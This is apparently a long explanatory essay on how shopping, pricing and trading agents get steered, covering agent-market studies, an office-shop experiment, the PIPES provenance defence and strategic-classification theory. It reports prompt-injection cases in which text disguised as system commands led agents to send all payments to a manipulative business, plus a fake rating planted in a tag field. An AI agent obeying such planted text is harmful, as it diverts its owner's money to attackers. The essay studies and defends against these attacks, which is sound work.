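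These premiums are much smaller than the 65% to 138% that Allouah and colleagues estimated for "Overall Pick". The two studies tested different models and tags, and a price gap is also hard to miss when two products are otherwise identical. In a real shop, where products differ in many ways, an agent might pay more for a cue than Buecheler and colleagues found. The two studies had similar results for scarcity. No model that engaged with the task would pay more than 2% extra for a product that was running out, and Claude Sonnet chose that product only 19% of the time at equal prices.

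### Quick replies and invented awards

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft project, simulated a market in which agents acted for both customers and businesses. The customers' agents searched for restaurants or building contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, received proposals and paid. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

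Customers' agents accepted the first proposal to arrive between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and rarely accepted the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first proposal every time in some conditions. GPT-4.1 was the most balanced, but in the contractor market it still took the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13%.

A quick reply is a true signal that any business is allowed to send, and a business could exploit it by investing in speed instead of better food. These percentages don't show how much customers lost, since an early offer can also be the best one, but a separate experiment gives some idea. When the researchers gave agents a hundred search results instead of three, the value that customers got from their purchases fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues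 suspect that agents given more results talk to more unsuitable businesses and then accept an early proposal from one of them, but they didn't test this explanation directly.

The team also tested false statements and hidden instructions. Some restaurants claimed a fictitious Michelin listing, quoted invented reviews or warned of food poisoning at their rivals. Others included text disguised as a system command. GPT-4o and two smaller open models were vulnerable to several of these tactics, and hidden instructions often led them to send all their payments to the manipulative business. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted the tactics, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so almost completely.

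Claude Sonnet 4.5 was therefore the best at resisting lies and commands but among the worst at resisting a fast reply. Its developers may well have trained it to distrust suspicious text, but a quick, honest offer contains nothing suspicious.

### Are more capable models steered less?

Newer models make fewer obvious mistakes. Allouah and colleagues showed agents listings that were identical except that one was 1% cheaper. Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to choose the cheaper one more than 63% of the time, and GPT-4o failed over 25% of the time. GPT-4.1 still missed a slightly cheaper item in about 9% of trials.

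The added sentences changed the larger models' choices more than those of the smallest models, which seems to suggest the opposite. But the small models weren't showing good judgement. GPT-4.1 Nano ignored the sentences because it nearly always chose whichever product it had viewed first, with an effect of 89 points. Ignoring evidence makes an agent hard to mislead with it, but also unsuitable for shopping.

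Following a nudge can also benefit an agent. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) had eight older models choose between baskets of hidden prizes, spending points to look inside. In some rounds the game offered the basket with the most prizes as a default. People ended up with it 88% of the time, while GPT-4o, o3-Mini and Claude 3 Haiku almost always took it. The default raised people's average earnings from 161 points to 175, and GPT-4o Mini's from 143 to 180.

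*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) repeated a shopping experiment on newer models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a smaller model from each of the three companies. Each of 3,600 agents bought six groceries in a simulated online shop, choosing between two products for each. In one version, the shop preselected one of the two products. In another, it labelled one as having the highest customer satisfaction. Half the agents had reasoning switched off, and the other half reasoned at length before acting.

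| Version of the shop | Target product chosen, reasoning off | Target product chosen, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No nudge | About 50% | About 50% |
| Product already selected | 92% | 86% |
| "Highest satisfaction" label | 96% | 98% |

Each product was the target for half the agents, so the products' own merits can't explain the results. Reasoning made agents less likely to choose the preselected product, especially Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose rate fell from 84% to 48%, or roughly chance. But it made them more likely to choose the product with the satisfaction label, raising GPT-5.4-mini's rate from 91% to 99%. Preselection affected the smaller models more than the larger ones, while the reverse was true of the label.

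Halimeh and colleagues explain this with a theory from psychology that distinguishes fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. A simpler explanation may be enough. A better reasoner should ignore the shop's preselection, which is almost no evidence of a product's quality, and follow the label about customers' satisfaction. Customers' satisfaction is quite informative, especially when the shop otherwise offers only a picture and a short description.

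If that is right, greater capability has much the same limits as further training. It should help an agent recognize that two phrasings describe the same return rate, but not help it detect misleading evidence that looks just like honest evidence. The experiments can't settle this, partly because none of them includes the strongest models available at the end of 2026.

### An office shop that gave things away

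In June 2025, Anthropic published the results of Project Vend, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month and lost a few hundred dollars. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers over Slack. Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner, restocked the shelves. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the agent's instructions in *Project Vend*: its task was to generate profits, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0.

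According to Anthropic, customers persuaded the agent to hand out many discount codes, which many others then used to lower prices it had already quoted. The agent also gave some items away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. An employee's light-hearted request for a tungsten cube had set off a craze for metal objects. The agent priced some of these below cost because, in Anthropic's explanation quoted by Willison, it offered prices "without doing any research".

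The agent also gave Anthropic's employees a 25% discount. If a drink cost the shop $2.40 and sold for $3.00, the discount would turn a 60-cent profit into a 15-cent loss. One employee pointed out that 99% of the customers worked for Anthropic. The agent called this an excellent point, but The Decoder reports that it never stuck to changes for long.

Any customer may ask a shopkeeper for a discount, and the agent understood these requests correctly. Customers who asked because they had noticed that it always gave in were steering it, while others probably just wanted a lower price. Some of its failures had nothing to do with steering. For example, it turned down an offer of $100 for a product worth $15, which the customer surely wanted it to accept.

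For the second phase, Anthropic gave the agent software for keeping track of customers and added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to set business goals and approve strategies. The Decoder reports that discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. Anthropic found that the shop largely stopped having loss-making weeks, even as it expanded to New York and London, but concluded that the gap between "capable" and "completely robust" remained wide. The company kept changing the set-up, so it is hard to tell which change helped most. A fixed limit on what the agent could spend or give away would have capped the losses, but it wouldn't have made the agent harder to persuade.

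The shop was small, and employees of an AI company are probably keener than most customers to test an AI shopkeeper's limits. But a shop open to the public would also attract people who wanted to exploit it, and they would have more to gain than the employees did.

### Checking where information came from

Before acting on a piece of information, an agent can also check who supplied it and whether that source would normally supply that kind of information. In *PIPES*, Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh (2026) automated both checks at the chip company NVIDIA.

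In one example, a user tells an agent to order noodles from the highest-rated restaurant. One restaurant has a rating of 3.9 on the delivery platform, but its owner uses a field meant for tags such as "spicy" to claim that the rating is now 4.9. An agent that treats the whole listing as one block of text may believe this and order there, although another restaurant has a real rating of 4.5. A filter that reviews the agent's actions will probably approve the order, because the user wanted to order from the highest-rated restaurant.

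PIPES screens the listing before the agent reads it:

1. It divides the listing into fields and identifies who controls each one. The restaurant writes its tags, while the platform supplies the rating.
2. A language model compares each piece of free text with a description of what the field should contain. A tag should describe the food or the restaurant, not report a rating.
3. The same model checks whether the text contradicts a more trusted source, which here is the platform's own rating.
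4. PIPES removes any text that fails either check and passes on the rest.

Emails and web pages can contain almost anything, so PIPES uses the agent's recent actions to infer what each one should contain. If the agent opened an inbox to find a login code from GitHub, a message from another sender about a different subject fails the check.

The researchers tested PIPES on 195 attacks for each of two models. The attacker was a language model that had ten attempts at each attack and could read the defence's reasoning after every failure.

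| Agent | Attacks that succeeded, without and with PIPES | Score on ordinary tasks, without and with PIPES |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 84.7%, then 2.3% | 90.6%, then 92.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.6%, then 1.1% | 84.0%, then 86.5% |

Across the delivery, in-store and travel tasks, PIPES reduced a determined attacker's success rate against Gemma to 2.8%. With PromptArmor, an older defence that searches for injected instructions, the rate was 19.1%.

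PIPES is only partly relevant to valid signals, because every attack in the test inserted text into a tool's response that its source had no authority to supply. The researchers left out fields such as prices, which have no room for persuasive text. They also acknowledge that a false value can pass if it comes from the expected source, fits expectations and contradicts nothing more trusted. A true value passes even more easily. The table shows how the two checks apply to signals from this and earlier sections.

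| Signal | Would the checks stop it? | What else could the agent do? |
|---|---|---|
| A restaurant's tag claims a platform rating of 4.9 | Yes | Read the platform's own rating |
| A false claim of 10,000 customers | Perhaps, if a trusted sales figure contradicts it | Look for an independent sales figure |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it", if true | No | Convert every such claim to a return rate |
| A place in the top row | No | Choose again with the products in a different order |
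| The first proposal to arrive | No | Wait for others |
| A real listing of two kettles at $24 | No | Ask how many are in stock |

Most of the remedies in the last column take little extra work. For example, an agent can choose again with the products in a different order, which is how the researchers separated the effect of position from that of the product. A different choice would show that position had influenced the agent.

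### Asking a second source

Kariyappa and colleagues describe earlier work by Michael Schlichtkrull on how false documents can mislead research agents without containing any commands. His defence has the agent compare each document with others that might support or refute it, and judge which sources to trust. This works well against false statements, but when a signal is true and misleading, the agent has to consider what the signal leaves out instead.

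Suppose a fraction q of sudden price cuts are bait, taking the bait costs L, and an extra check costs c, including the cost of any delay. If the check always exposes bait, it is worth making when

q × L > c

The kettle program's owner lost $240 to the reseller. Even if only one sudden price cut in a hundred were bait, asking about stock would be worth up to $2.40 each time, far more than a website query costs. A market maker is less able to make such checks, because the price may move before the answer arrives.

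The second source also has to be independent of the first. A best-seller badge and a large number of reviews may both result from the same burst of purchases, so one adds little support to the other. If the kettle program checked another shop before matching the reseller's $24, it might find that the other shop's program had already matched that price. The kettle program would then have found two real offers at $24 without detecting that the reseller's offer covered only two kettles.

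## Decision rules that expect gaming

Asking a second source helps an agent that already suspects a particular signal. Its owner can also assume from the start that sellers and traders will adapt to whatever rule the agent follows, and choose a rule that still works once they have. Computer scientists call the study of such rules strategic classification. Most of these researchers were thinking of bank loans, university places and spam, so the theory needs some testing before anyone uses it against spoofers.

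### A rule that everyone can read

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that the number of books in a family's home predicts how well a child will do at school. If a school used this number for admissions, parents could buy an attic full of unread books. The paper defines gaming as using methods that give someone an unintended advantage "while not dishonest or against the rules". The parents really own the books, and anyone may buy them, but the purchase misleads the school, much as an adversary's permitted actions mislead the agent it steers.

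The model is a game with two moves. First, a designer publishes a rule f, which accepts or rejects every possible description of a subject. Each subject then reads the rule and may change its description from x to y at a cost c(x, y), which the designer also knows. If acceptance is worth 1 and rejection 0, the subject's best response is

Δ(x) = the y that maximises f(y) − c(x, y)

A subject whom the rule already accepts stays put. Any other subject moves to the cheapest acceptable description if that costs less than 1, and otherwise doesn't bother. (Hardt and colleagues score rejection as −1, so their cut-off is 2.) The designer wants the decision to match h(x), the subject's true qualification, which depends on the original description. The best rule is therefore the f that maximises

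Pr[f(Δ(x)) = h(x)]

Suppose x is a score between 0 and 1, with subjects spread evenly over that range, and those who start at 0.5 or above are qualified. Admission is worth 1 to each subject and shifting the score costs 4 per unit, so nobody will shift it by more than 0.25. Assume that subjects who would just break even make the shift. If the designer sets the threshold at 0.5, everyone who starts at 0.25 or above will get in. A threshold of 0.75 admits only the qualified, and all of them. Someone who starts at 0.45 would stay out, because reaching 0.75 would cost 1.2.

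Those between 0.5 and 0.75 have to pay to prove what was already true. A subject at 0.6, for example, pays 0.6.

In general, if shifting the score costs k per unit, a threshold of t admits everyone from t − 1/k, so the designer should set t at 0.5 + 1/k. This rule depends on an accurate estimate of k. If the designer believes that k is 4 but it is really 2, the threshold of 0.75 admits everyone from 0.25 up, including half of the unqualified. A threshold of 1 would exclude them. If k is below 2, no threshold is high enough, because scores stop at 1, and once k is 1 or less, faking the top score is worthwhile for everyone. When faking costs almost nothing, the designer has to drop the feature, much as the learners in Wang and Hoang's simulated market ignored the price level where false bids were usually placed.

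### How far the theorems go

A threshold is an obvious choice for a single score. Hardt and colleagues proved that it is also enough for much more complicated descriptions, provided that costs are separable. In the simplest version, each description x has a price g(x), and moving from x to y costs the difference:

c(x, y) = max{0, g(y) − g(x)}

A family with 50 books that wants to look like one with 100 pays for 50 more. Under such costs, subjects can switch for free between descriptions with the same price, so the designer gains nothing by treating them differently. Any rule has the same effect as some threshold on g. The designer can find a nearly optimal threshold from a moderate number of labelled examples, even if the true distinction between qualified and unqualified subjects is too complicated to learn efficiently.

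They also tried the method on review spam from a Brazilian social network, using a rough model of how hard it would be for spammers to change their messages. The method beat a standard classifier even when this model was inaccurate and the spammers gamed only a little. But the researchers simulated the gaming, so they did not test the method against real spammers.

*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) criticises the assumption that costs are separable. Under this assumption, moving between any two descriptions must be free in at least one direction. For instance, a family with many books and poor grades could turn into one with few books and good grades at no cost.

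Hardt and colleagues proved that, without that assumption, coming close to the best rule is NP-hard, even if costs behave like ordinary distances and the designer knows who is qualified. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) accordingly treats finding the best rule as intractable and studies local optima instead. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) describes a very simple class of rules that becomes impossible to learn from examples once subjects respond, even with simple costs.

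An agent's owner therefore can't count on a general method for finding the best possible decision rule. Even without that rule, the owner can follow the theory's useful advice and ask how hard each observation would be to fake.

### Who pays for a stricter rule

In Milli, Dragan and colleagues' *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018), the cost that falls on qualified subjects is called social burden. It is the least that a qualified subject would have to spend to get accepted, averaged over all of them. Milli and her co-authors proved that when a designer defends against gaming, any gain to the designer comes with an increase in this burden. For the example above, the figures are:

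| Threshold | Lowest score admitted | Wrong decisions | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 25% | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.35 | 15% | 0.04 |
| 0.70 | 0.45 | 5% | 0.16 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0% | 0.25 |
| 0.85 | 0.60 | 10% | 0.49 |

Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.60 removes ten percentage points of error and adds 0.04 to the burden on subjects, while removing the last five points adds another 0.09. A designer who cared about the subjects might therefore stop before reaching perfect accuracy. Raising the threshold past that point increases both error and burden.

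Honest sellers would suffer if shopping and pricing agents became more suspicious. A pricing program that ignored every listing of fewer than ten kettles would not be misled by the reseller's listing of two, but it would also ignore small shops that really had only a few to sell.

Shifting a score also costs some subjects more than others. Suppose it costs one group 2 per unit and another group of equal size 4. A threshold of 0.75 is right for the second group but admits members of the first whose original scores are as low as 0.25. A threshold of 1 is right for the first group but excludes members of the second whose original scores are between 0.5 and 0.75. With any threshold between 0.75 and 1, one decision in eight is wrong, and the designer can only choose whether the mistakes favour the first group or hurt the second.

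Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) proved in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* that subsidies meant to help the second group with its costs can leave both groups worse off, because the designer responds with a stricter threshold. This can happen even with a single group. If a subsidy halves the cost of raising a score, from 4 to 2 per unit, the designer moves the threshold from 0.75 to 1. A subject at 0.6 used to pay 0.6 to reach the threshold and now pays 0.8. One at 0.8 used to pay nothing and now pays 0.4, and no unqualified subject gets in.

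### Gaming and real improvement

So far, raising the score has changed nothing else about the subject. Sometimes it does, as when a pupil raises an exam score by learning the material. If every increase in x were of this kind, the designer could leave the threshold at 0.5. Subjects who start at 0.25 or above would raise x to reach it, and all of them would then be qualified.

The subjects' behaviour is the same in both cases, so the designer has to know whether the feature causes qualification or is only correlated with it. This is the theme of *Strategic classification is causal modeling in disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020). A shopping agent that favours products with few returns has the same problem. A seller can reduce returns by making a better kettle or by making kettles harder to return, and the agent can't tell which from the return rate alone.

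Many features allow both. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) describes a loan applicant who falls just short of acceptance. The applicant could earn a credential for 0.6, overstate income for 0.3 or overstate assets for 0.2. In the basic model, the lender can only give assets less weight or ignore them, even though honest applicants' assets are informative. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also let the lender check some claims.

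Acceptance is worth 1 to the applicant and getting caught is worth −1, so an applicant caught faking ends up 2 worse off than if they had been accepted. If the lender checks a claim with probability p, the total expected cost of faking it is the cost of the fake plus 2p.

| Option | Price without checks | With 5% checked | With 40% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earn the credential | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
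| Overstate income | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Overstate assets | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

The applicant lies about assets when the checking rate is 5% and earns the credential when it is 40%. The switch comes at 20%, where lying about assets costs 0.6, the same as earning the credential. At that rate, the lender can give assets their full weight again.

In the model, welfare is highest when the lender checks just enough to deter faking. Checking more is wasteful, and it can do harm if audits sometimes accuse honest people. Applicants care only about the product of the detection rate and the penalty, so a lender that doesn't suffer from its own false accusations prefers rare checks and severe penalties. A planner who counts the harm to the accused prefers frequent checks and mild penalties.

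Subsidies also look better in *To Give or Not to Give?* (2025), which studies a subsidy that makes real improvement cheaper but doesn't change the cost of faking it. Under certain assumptions about costs, the designer gains from the subsidy, and a large enough one narrows the gap between groups in how many people improve. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan's subsidy made gaming cheaper, which explains most of the difference between their results and these.

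Audits of this kind catch false statements, so a true listing of two kettles or a spoofer's real bid would still pass.

### What it costs to fake a phone habit

All these rules need an estimate of how hard it is to fake behavior. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) was the first to test such a rule on people with a real reason to game it, using 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Many Kenyans borrow from apps that decide how much to lend based on how the applicant uses the phone. At the time of the experiment, 27% of Kenyan adults owed money on such a loan. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending, so they built an app that estimated a person's income, intelligence or other characteristics and paid the person according to the estimate.

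The app recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, and each week it gave every participant a "challenge". In some weeks, the payment was the same whatever they did, which revealed their normal habits. In others, the app paid for one behaviour at a random rate, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call. A few participants had to pay for the behaviour instead. In the last stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) to anyone who used the phone like a certain type of person, such as a high earner.

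The researchers made gaming fairly easy. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), they ran focus groups to find the best ways to change each behaviour, then discussed such methods with every participant.

To get from payments to costs, they assumed that a change of size d costs ½kd², where k is large for behaviours that are hard to change. If the rule pays β per unit, a participant gains most from a change of

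d = β / k

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) estimate that paying one US cent per text leads a typical participant to send about 29 more texts a week. The same payment per call produces about two more outgoing calls, but less than one more incoming call. Their online appendix lists estimates for more than 60 behaviours, and some of the largest are for habits that barely responded to money.

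People also differed in gaming ability, and someone at the 90th percentile found it twice as easy to change a behaviour as someone at the 10th. These differences matter more than the average. If everyone sent 29 extra texts, the designer could subtract 29 from each count and lose no information, just as a threshold of 0.75 corrects perfectly when gaming is equally hard for all subjects. But if some people send 20 extra and others 40, the designer can no longer tell from the counts who normally sends more.

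The researchers then built two rules for each characteristic. A standard rule assumed that people would keep their usual habits, while a gaming-aware rule used the estimated costs to predict how they would respond. To keep the rules readable on a small screen, neither could use more than three behaviours. For income, the two rules added or subtracted these amounts:

| Behaviour | Standard rule, cents per unit | Gaming-aware rule, cents per unit |
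|---|---|---|
| Call made | +0.625 | +0.542 |
| Text sent | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Text received | +0.065 | 0 |
| Text sent or received in the evening | 0 | −0.121 |

The gaming-aware rule cut the weight on texts sent by 73% but the weight on calls by only 13%, since calls are harder to fake. The app assigned one of the rules at random. It also chose at random whether participants saw the formula, with a calculator for trying out different habits, or only the goal. The next table gives the typical difference between what people received and what they should have received, across all the characteristics.

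| Rule | Formula kept secret | Formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Gaming-aware | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. Disclosing the formula and switching to the gaming-aware rule at the same time would raise the error by only 9.3%. The difference between the two disclosed rules is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). For income alone, the errors were $3.68 and $3.48, a difference that could easily be due to chance with so few participants.

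This is the best evidence that designers can measure how hard faking is and use the result. But participants had only a week at a time and a few dollars at stake, which made the test easier because they may not have found the best tricks. Phone habits also explained less than 3% of the variation between people in income and intelligence, which made the test harder because there was little accuracy to protect. Even the best rule's typical error was about as large as the average payment.

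The cost model also predicted the gaming-aware rule's error under disclosure much more accurately than the standard rule's. It predicted $4.02 for the gaming-aware rule, close to the actual $4.13, but $7.78 for the standard rule, whose actual error was $4.64.

Few owners of a shopping agent will run an experiment on 1,557 people. Björkegren and colleagues also tested guesses as a substitute, asking 171 people, including researchers and online workers, how Kenyans would respond to each payment. The guesses had only a 0.30 correlation with the measured costs. Yet in a simulation of the disclosed income rule, using the guesses reduced the error from $3.88 to $3.64, compared with $3.59 using the measured costs. They made no real difference for intelligence. A rough ranking of what is easy to fake may provide much of the benefit.

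### Keeping subjects guessing

A designer can also make gaming unattractive by leaving the outcome partly to chance. In the threshold example, a subject who crosses the line goes from certain rejection to certain acceptance, which makes gaming worthwhile. If the chance of acceptance is instead zero up to a score of 0.375 and then rises steadily to 1 at 0.625, each extra 0.01 of score in that range raises the chance by four percentage points. That increase is worth 0.04 to the subject but also costs 0.04, so nobody gains by raising their score.

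The random rule gets 6.25% of its decisions wrong, all of them near the boundary, while the threshold of 0.75 gets none wrong. But under that threshold, qualified subjects waste an average of 0.125 units of effort per subject in the whole population, and under the random rule they waste none. If one wrong decision is as bad as one unit of wasted effort, the random rule is better.

Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, study rules of this kind. They count only the effort that qualified people actually make, whereas social burden also includes the effort that those who give up would have needed to make. The difference matters for strict rules. With a threshold of 0.85, the social burden is 0.49 per qualified person, but the effort actually made is only 0.25, because those below 0.6 don't try.

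One drawback of randomness is that two people with identical scores can get different answers for no reason other than chance. Another is that once nobody is gaming, it becomes tempting for the designer to switch to a plain threshold of 0.5, which would then make no mistakes. But if subjects expect that switch, they will start gaming again, so the designer has to keep the promise to randomize.

Keeping the formula secret seems simpler, and the Kenyan results give this some support. When participants didn't know the formula, only 38.5% of the measured effects on their behaviour were in the direction the rule rewarded, compared with 75.4% when they did. People trying to look like high earners tended to make fewer calls and send more texts, both of which lowered their payment.

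But secrecy can also undermine a rule that allows for gaming. The threshold of 0.75 works only if qualified subjects know that they have to reach it. A qualified subject at 0.6 who guesses that the threshold is 0.6 will stay put and be rejected. One who guesses 0.9 will decide that moving there isn't worth 1.2, and will also be rejected. *Strategic classification in the dark* (Ghalme et al., 2021) extends the model to rules that subjects know only in part.

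Decision rules don't stay secret either. Hardt and colleagues point out that rules leak and that outsiders can often work them out from the decisions. Björkegren and colleagues describe a case, first reported by Bloomberg, in which a fraudster studied the approvals of a lender that scored applicants on their phone use. Over several months, he used 30 SIM cards to generate data and figure out the algorithm. He then took $30,000 in one day and vanished.

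### Where a hostile adversary breaks the model

The man with 30 SIM cards was subject to a decision rule, but he doesn't fit the theory's basic model. That model assumes that the designer knows how much money or effort gaming takes, that each subject cares only about being accepted itself, that subjects act once, and that the rule stays fixed.

Designers rarely know an adversary's costs, which can vary widely. In Cartea and colleagues' data, a briefly held bid for Tesla shares was about thirty times as likely to trade as one for Cisco shares. A threshold tuned to one exact cost is therefore unreliable, and a cautious one is safer. If the designer knows only that a unit of score costs between 2 and 4, a threshold of 1 keeps out every unqualified subject across that range, but if the true cost is 4, it also turns away half of the qualified ones. An agent's owner who loses more from one bad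 trade than from several missed good ones would accept that. Giving less weight to easily manipulated signals also works without exact costs, since even the poor guesses in the Kenyan survey were good enough to help with income.

The assumption about motives fails in two ways. First, the adversary may profit from something other than the decision itself, as Eisenberg did when he raised the price of his own collateral. If acceptance is worth v instead of 1, the threshold has to be 0.5 + v/k. In the example, where k is 4, the threshold reaches the top of the scale when v is 2. If v is higher than that, unqualified subjects get in however strict the rule is, and if v is above 4, even an adversary starting at zero gains by moving to the top. The designer would then have to limit what an accepted subject can gain, for instance by capping the size of a loan or trade.

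Second, the adversary may want somebody else to fail. A seller could order a rival's kettles and send them all back, so that shopping agents see a high return rate. Every order and return would be real. Suppose the rival's true score is 0.8, and lowering it costs the saboteur 4 per unit, the same as raising it. With a threshold of 0.5, pushing the rival's score below the threshold costs more than 1.2. With the threshold of 0.75, which protects the agent from gaming, it costs just over 0.2. A defence against subjects who promote themselves can therefore make sabotage easier. The model doesn't capture this risk because each subject in it can change only its own description.

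Even so, the designer can work out the adversary's best response, provided that the calculation uses the adversary's real goal. Hardt and colleagues chose not to treat their game as zero-sum, because a school and a good student both gain from admission. Against a saboteur, the older zero-sum assumption may be more accurate.

Repeated attempts weaken randomised and secret rules the most. A subject with a 20% chance of acceptance has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Each attempt also reveals something about a secret rule, as the lender in Bloomberg's story found out. And an adversary may be able to create a signal once and use it many times. If raising a score by 0.5 costs 2 and the higher score lasts for three decisions worth 1 each, the adversary gains 1 overall, but would lose 1 if the score lasted for only one decision. The designer can still do the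 calculation by adding up costs and gains over the whole sequence, but this requires linking the actions to one adversary. A trading program can't do that in an anonymous order book, and a lender can't do it if the same person appears as 30 customers.

Of the model's assumptions, only the fixed rule sometimes fits steering very well. Timber Hill's robot followed the same rule for months while two traders chose their best responses to it. In the model, a designer benefits from committing to a rule only if the rule was chosen with those responses in mind. The robot's designers evidently hadn't done this. Many newer agents don't follow a fixed rule, however, because their owners regularly retrain them on recent data. An adversary can then accept a loss today to change the rule the agent follows tomorrow.

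## Agents that retrain on data they provoke

Retraining keeps an agent up to date with changing prices and habits, but some of the recent data is a response to the agent's own actions. If a shop's stocking program predicts high kettle sales, the shop orders more kettles and displays them by the door, and customers then buy more. At the next retraining, the program learns from those sales as if they would have happened anyway, including any purchases made by adversaries.

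### Predictions that change the data

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, described this loop mathematically. They call a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts. Let θ stand for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Standard theory assumes that data come from one fixed distribution. Here they come from D(θ), which depends on the model in use. A loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on a piece of data z, and the performative risk is its average loss on the data it provokes:

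PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model does better on the data it provokes, so retraining on that data returns the same model. The two differ because stability compares all models on the same data, even though each of the other models would have provoked different data.

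Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the forecast chance of heads is 0.5 + θ and the true chance is 0.7 + 0.2θ. The stable θ is 0.25, where the forecast and the true chance are both 75%. The optimal θ is one third, where the forecast is 83% and the true chance is 77%. The average squared error falls from 0.1875 to 0.1833 despite this mismatch, because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. Retraining would undo the improvement, since the best forecast for a coin that lands heads 77% of the time is 77%.

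### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

- The sensitivity ε limits how strongly the data respond to the model. If the parameters change by one unit, the data move by at most ε units on average.
- The constant γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards on either side of the best model. If γ is large, the data pin that model down firmly.
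- The constant β limits how much a change in the data can alter the pull that the data exert on the parameters during training.

Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks if εβ/γ is below 1. Perdomo and colleagues found that retraining may never settle if any one of the result's assumptions fails.

Suppose the stocking program forecasts weekly demand, and average demand is 10 + ε × forecast. Each week, the program uses the latest average demand as its new forecast. If the loss is the squared error, γ and β are both 2, so ε has to be below 1.

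| Retraining | Forecast, ε = 0.5 | Forecast, ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 |
| First | 15 | 22 |
| Second | 17.5 | 36.4 |
| Third | 18.75 | 53.7 |
| Fourth | 19.4 | 74.4 |
| Eventually | 20 | Grows without limit |

In a real shop, limited shelf space or money would eventually stop the growth, but discovering that ε is above 1 this way would be expensive.

### What an adversary gains from the loop

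If an adversary orders m extra kettles every week, the forecast settles at (10 + m) / (1 − ε). Each extra weekly order raises the forecast by 1 / (1 − ε).

| Sensitivity ε | Forecast without the adversary | Forecast with one extra order a week |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 22 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 55 |
| 0.95 | 200 | 220 |

The theorem guarantees convergence in every row, including the last, where a single order moves the forecast by 20, so a stable agent can still be very easy to steer.

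The adversary can also change the sensitivity by ordering in proportion to the forecast. Suppose customers' sensitivity is 0.5 and the adversary orders 0.3 kettles for each kettle forecast. The total sensitivity becomes 0.8, and the forecast climbs from 20 to 50. The adversary then buys 15 kettles a week and everybody else buys 35. If it ordered 0.6 per kettle forecast, the total sensitivity would be 1.1 and the forecast would keep rising.

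So far the shop has suffered little harm, since it sells all 50 kettles. It loses out when the adversary stops ordering. The shop has stocked 50 kettles but sells only 35, so it forecasts 35 for the next week and sells 27.5, and both forecasts and sales keep falling toward 20. If it ignores the leftovers when reordering, it ends up with 15 + 7.5 + 3.75 + …, or 30 unsold kettles, which it may have to sell off cheaply. A reseller waiting for that clearance would have placed only real orders.

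### A response that remembers

This scheme breaks an assumption behind the theorem. Perdomo and colleagues require D to stay fixed, so that the same model provokes the same data whenever the owner deploys it. But the reseller ordered 15 kettles in response to a forecast of 50 one week and none in response to the same forecast the next.

In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020) let the response depend on the previous data as well as on the model. One of their examples is close to the stocking program. Demand depends on both the forecast and the previous demand, each with sensitivity ε. Since the program's forecast is the previous demand, the two effects add up, and retraining converges only if ε is below 0.5. With a base of 10 and an ε of 0.6, demand would settle at 25 if it depended only on the forecast, but here it grows without limit.

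Brown and colleagues also studied an owner who retrains only after the population has settled under the current model. This can reduce the number of retrainings, but it leaves an outdated model in use for longer. They call the population an adversary, though a weaker one than a malicious adversary because it follows a fixed rule. A reseller who waits for the best week to stop isn't bound by such a rule.

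Retraining can fail even when others respond only to an agent's current model, if their response has a threshold. Suppose a trading program estimates θ, the probability that a large bid is sincere. If θ is 0.5 or more, spoofers move in and every large bid is false; otherwise they stay away and every large bid is sincere. A program that retrains on the latest round alternates between estimates of 0 and 1, and its squared error is always 1. A constant estimate of 0.5 would have an error of 0.25. The numbers come from a counterexample by Perdomo and colleagues; the spoofers are added here.

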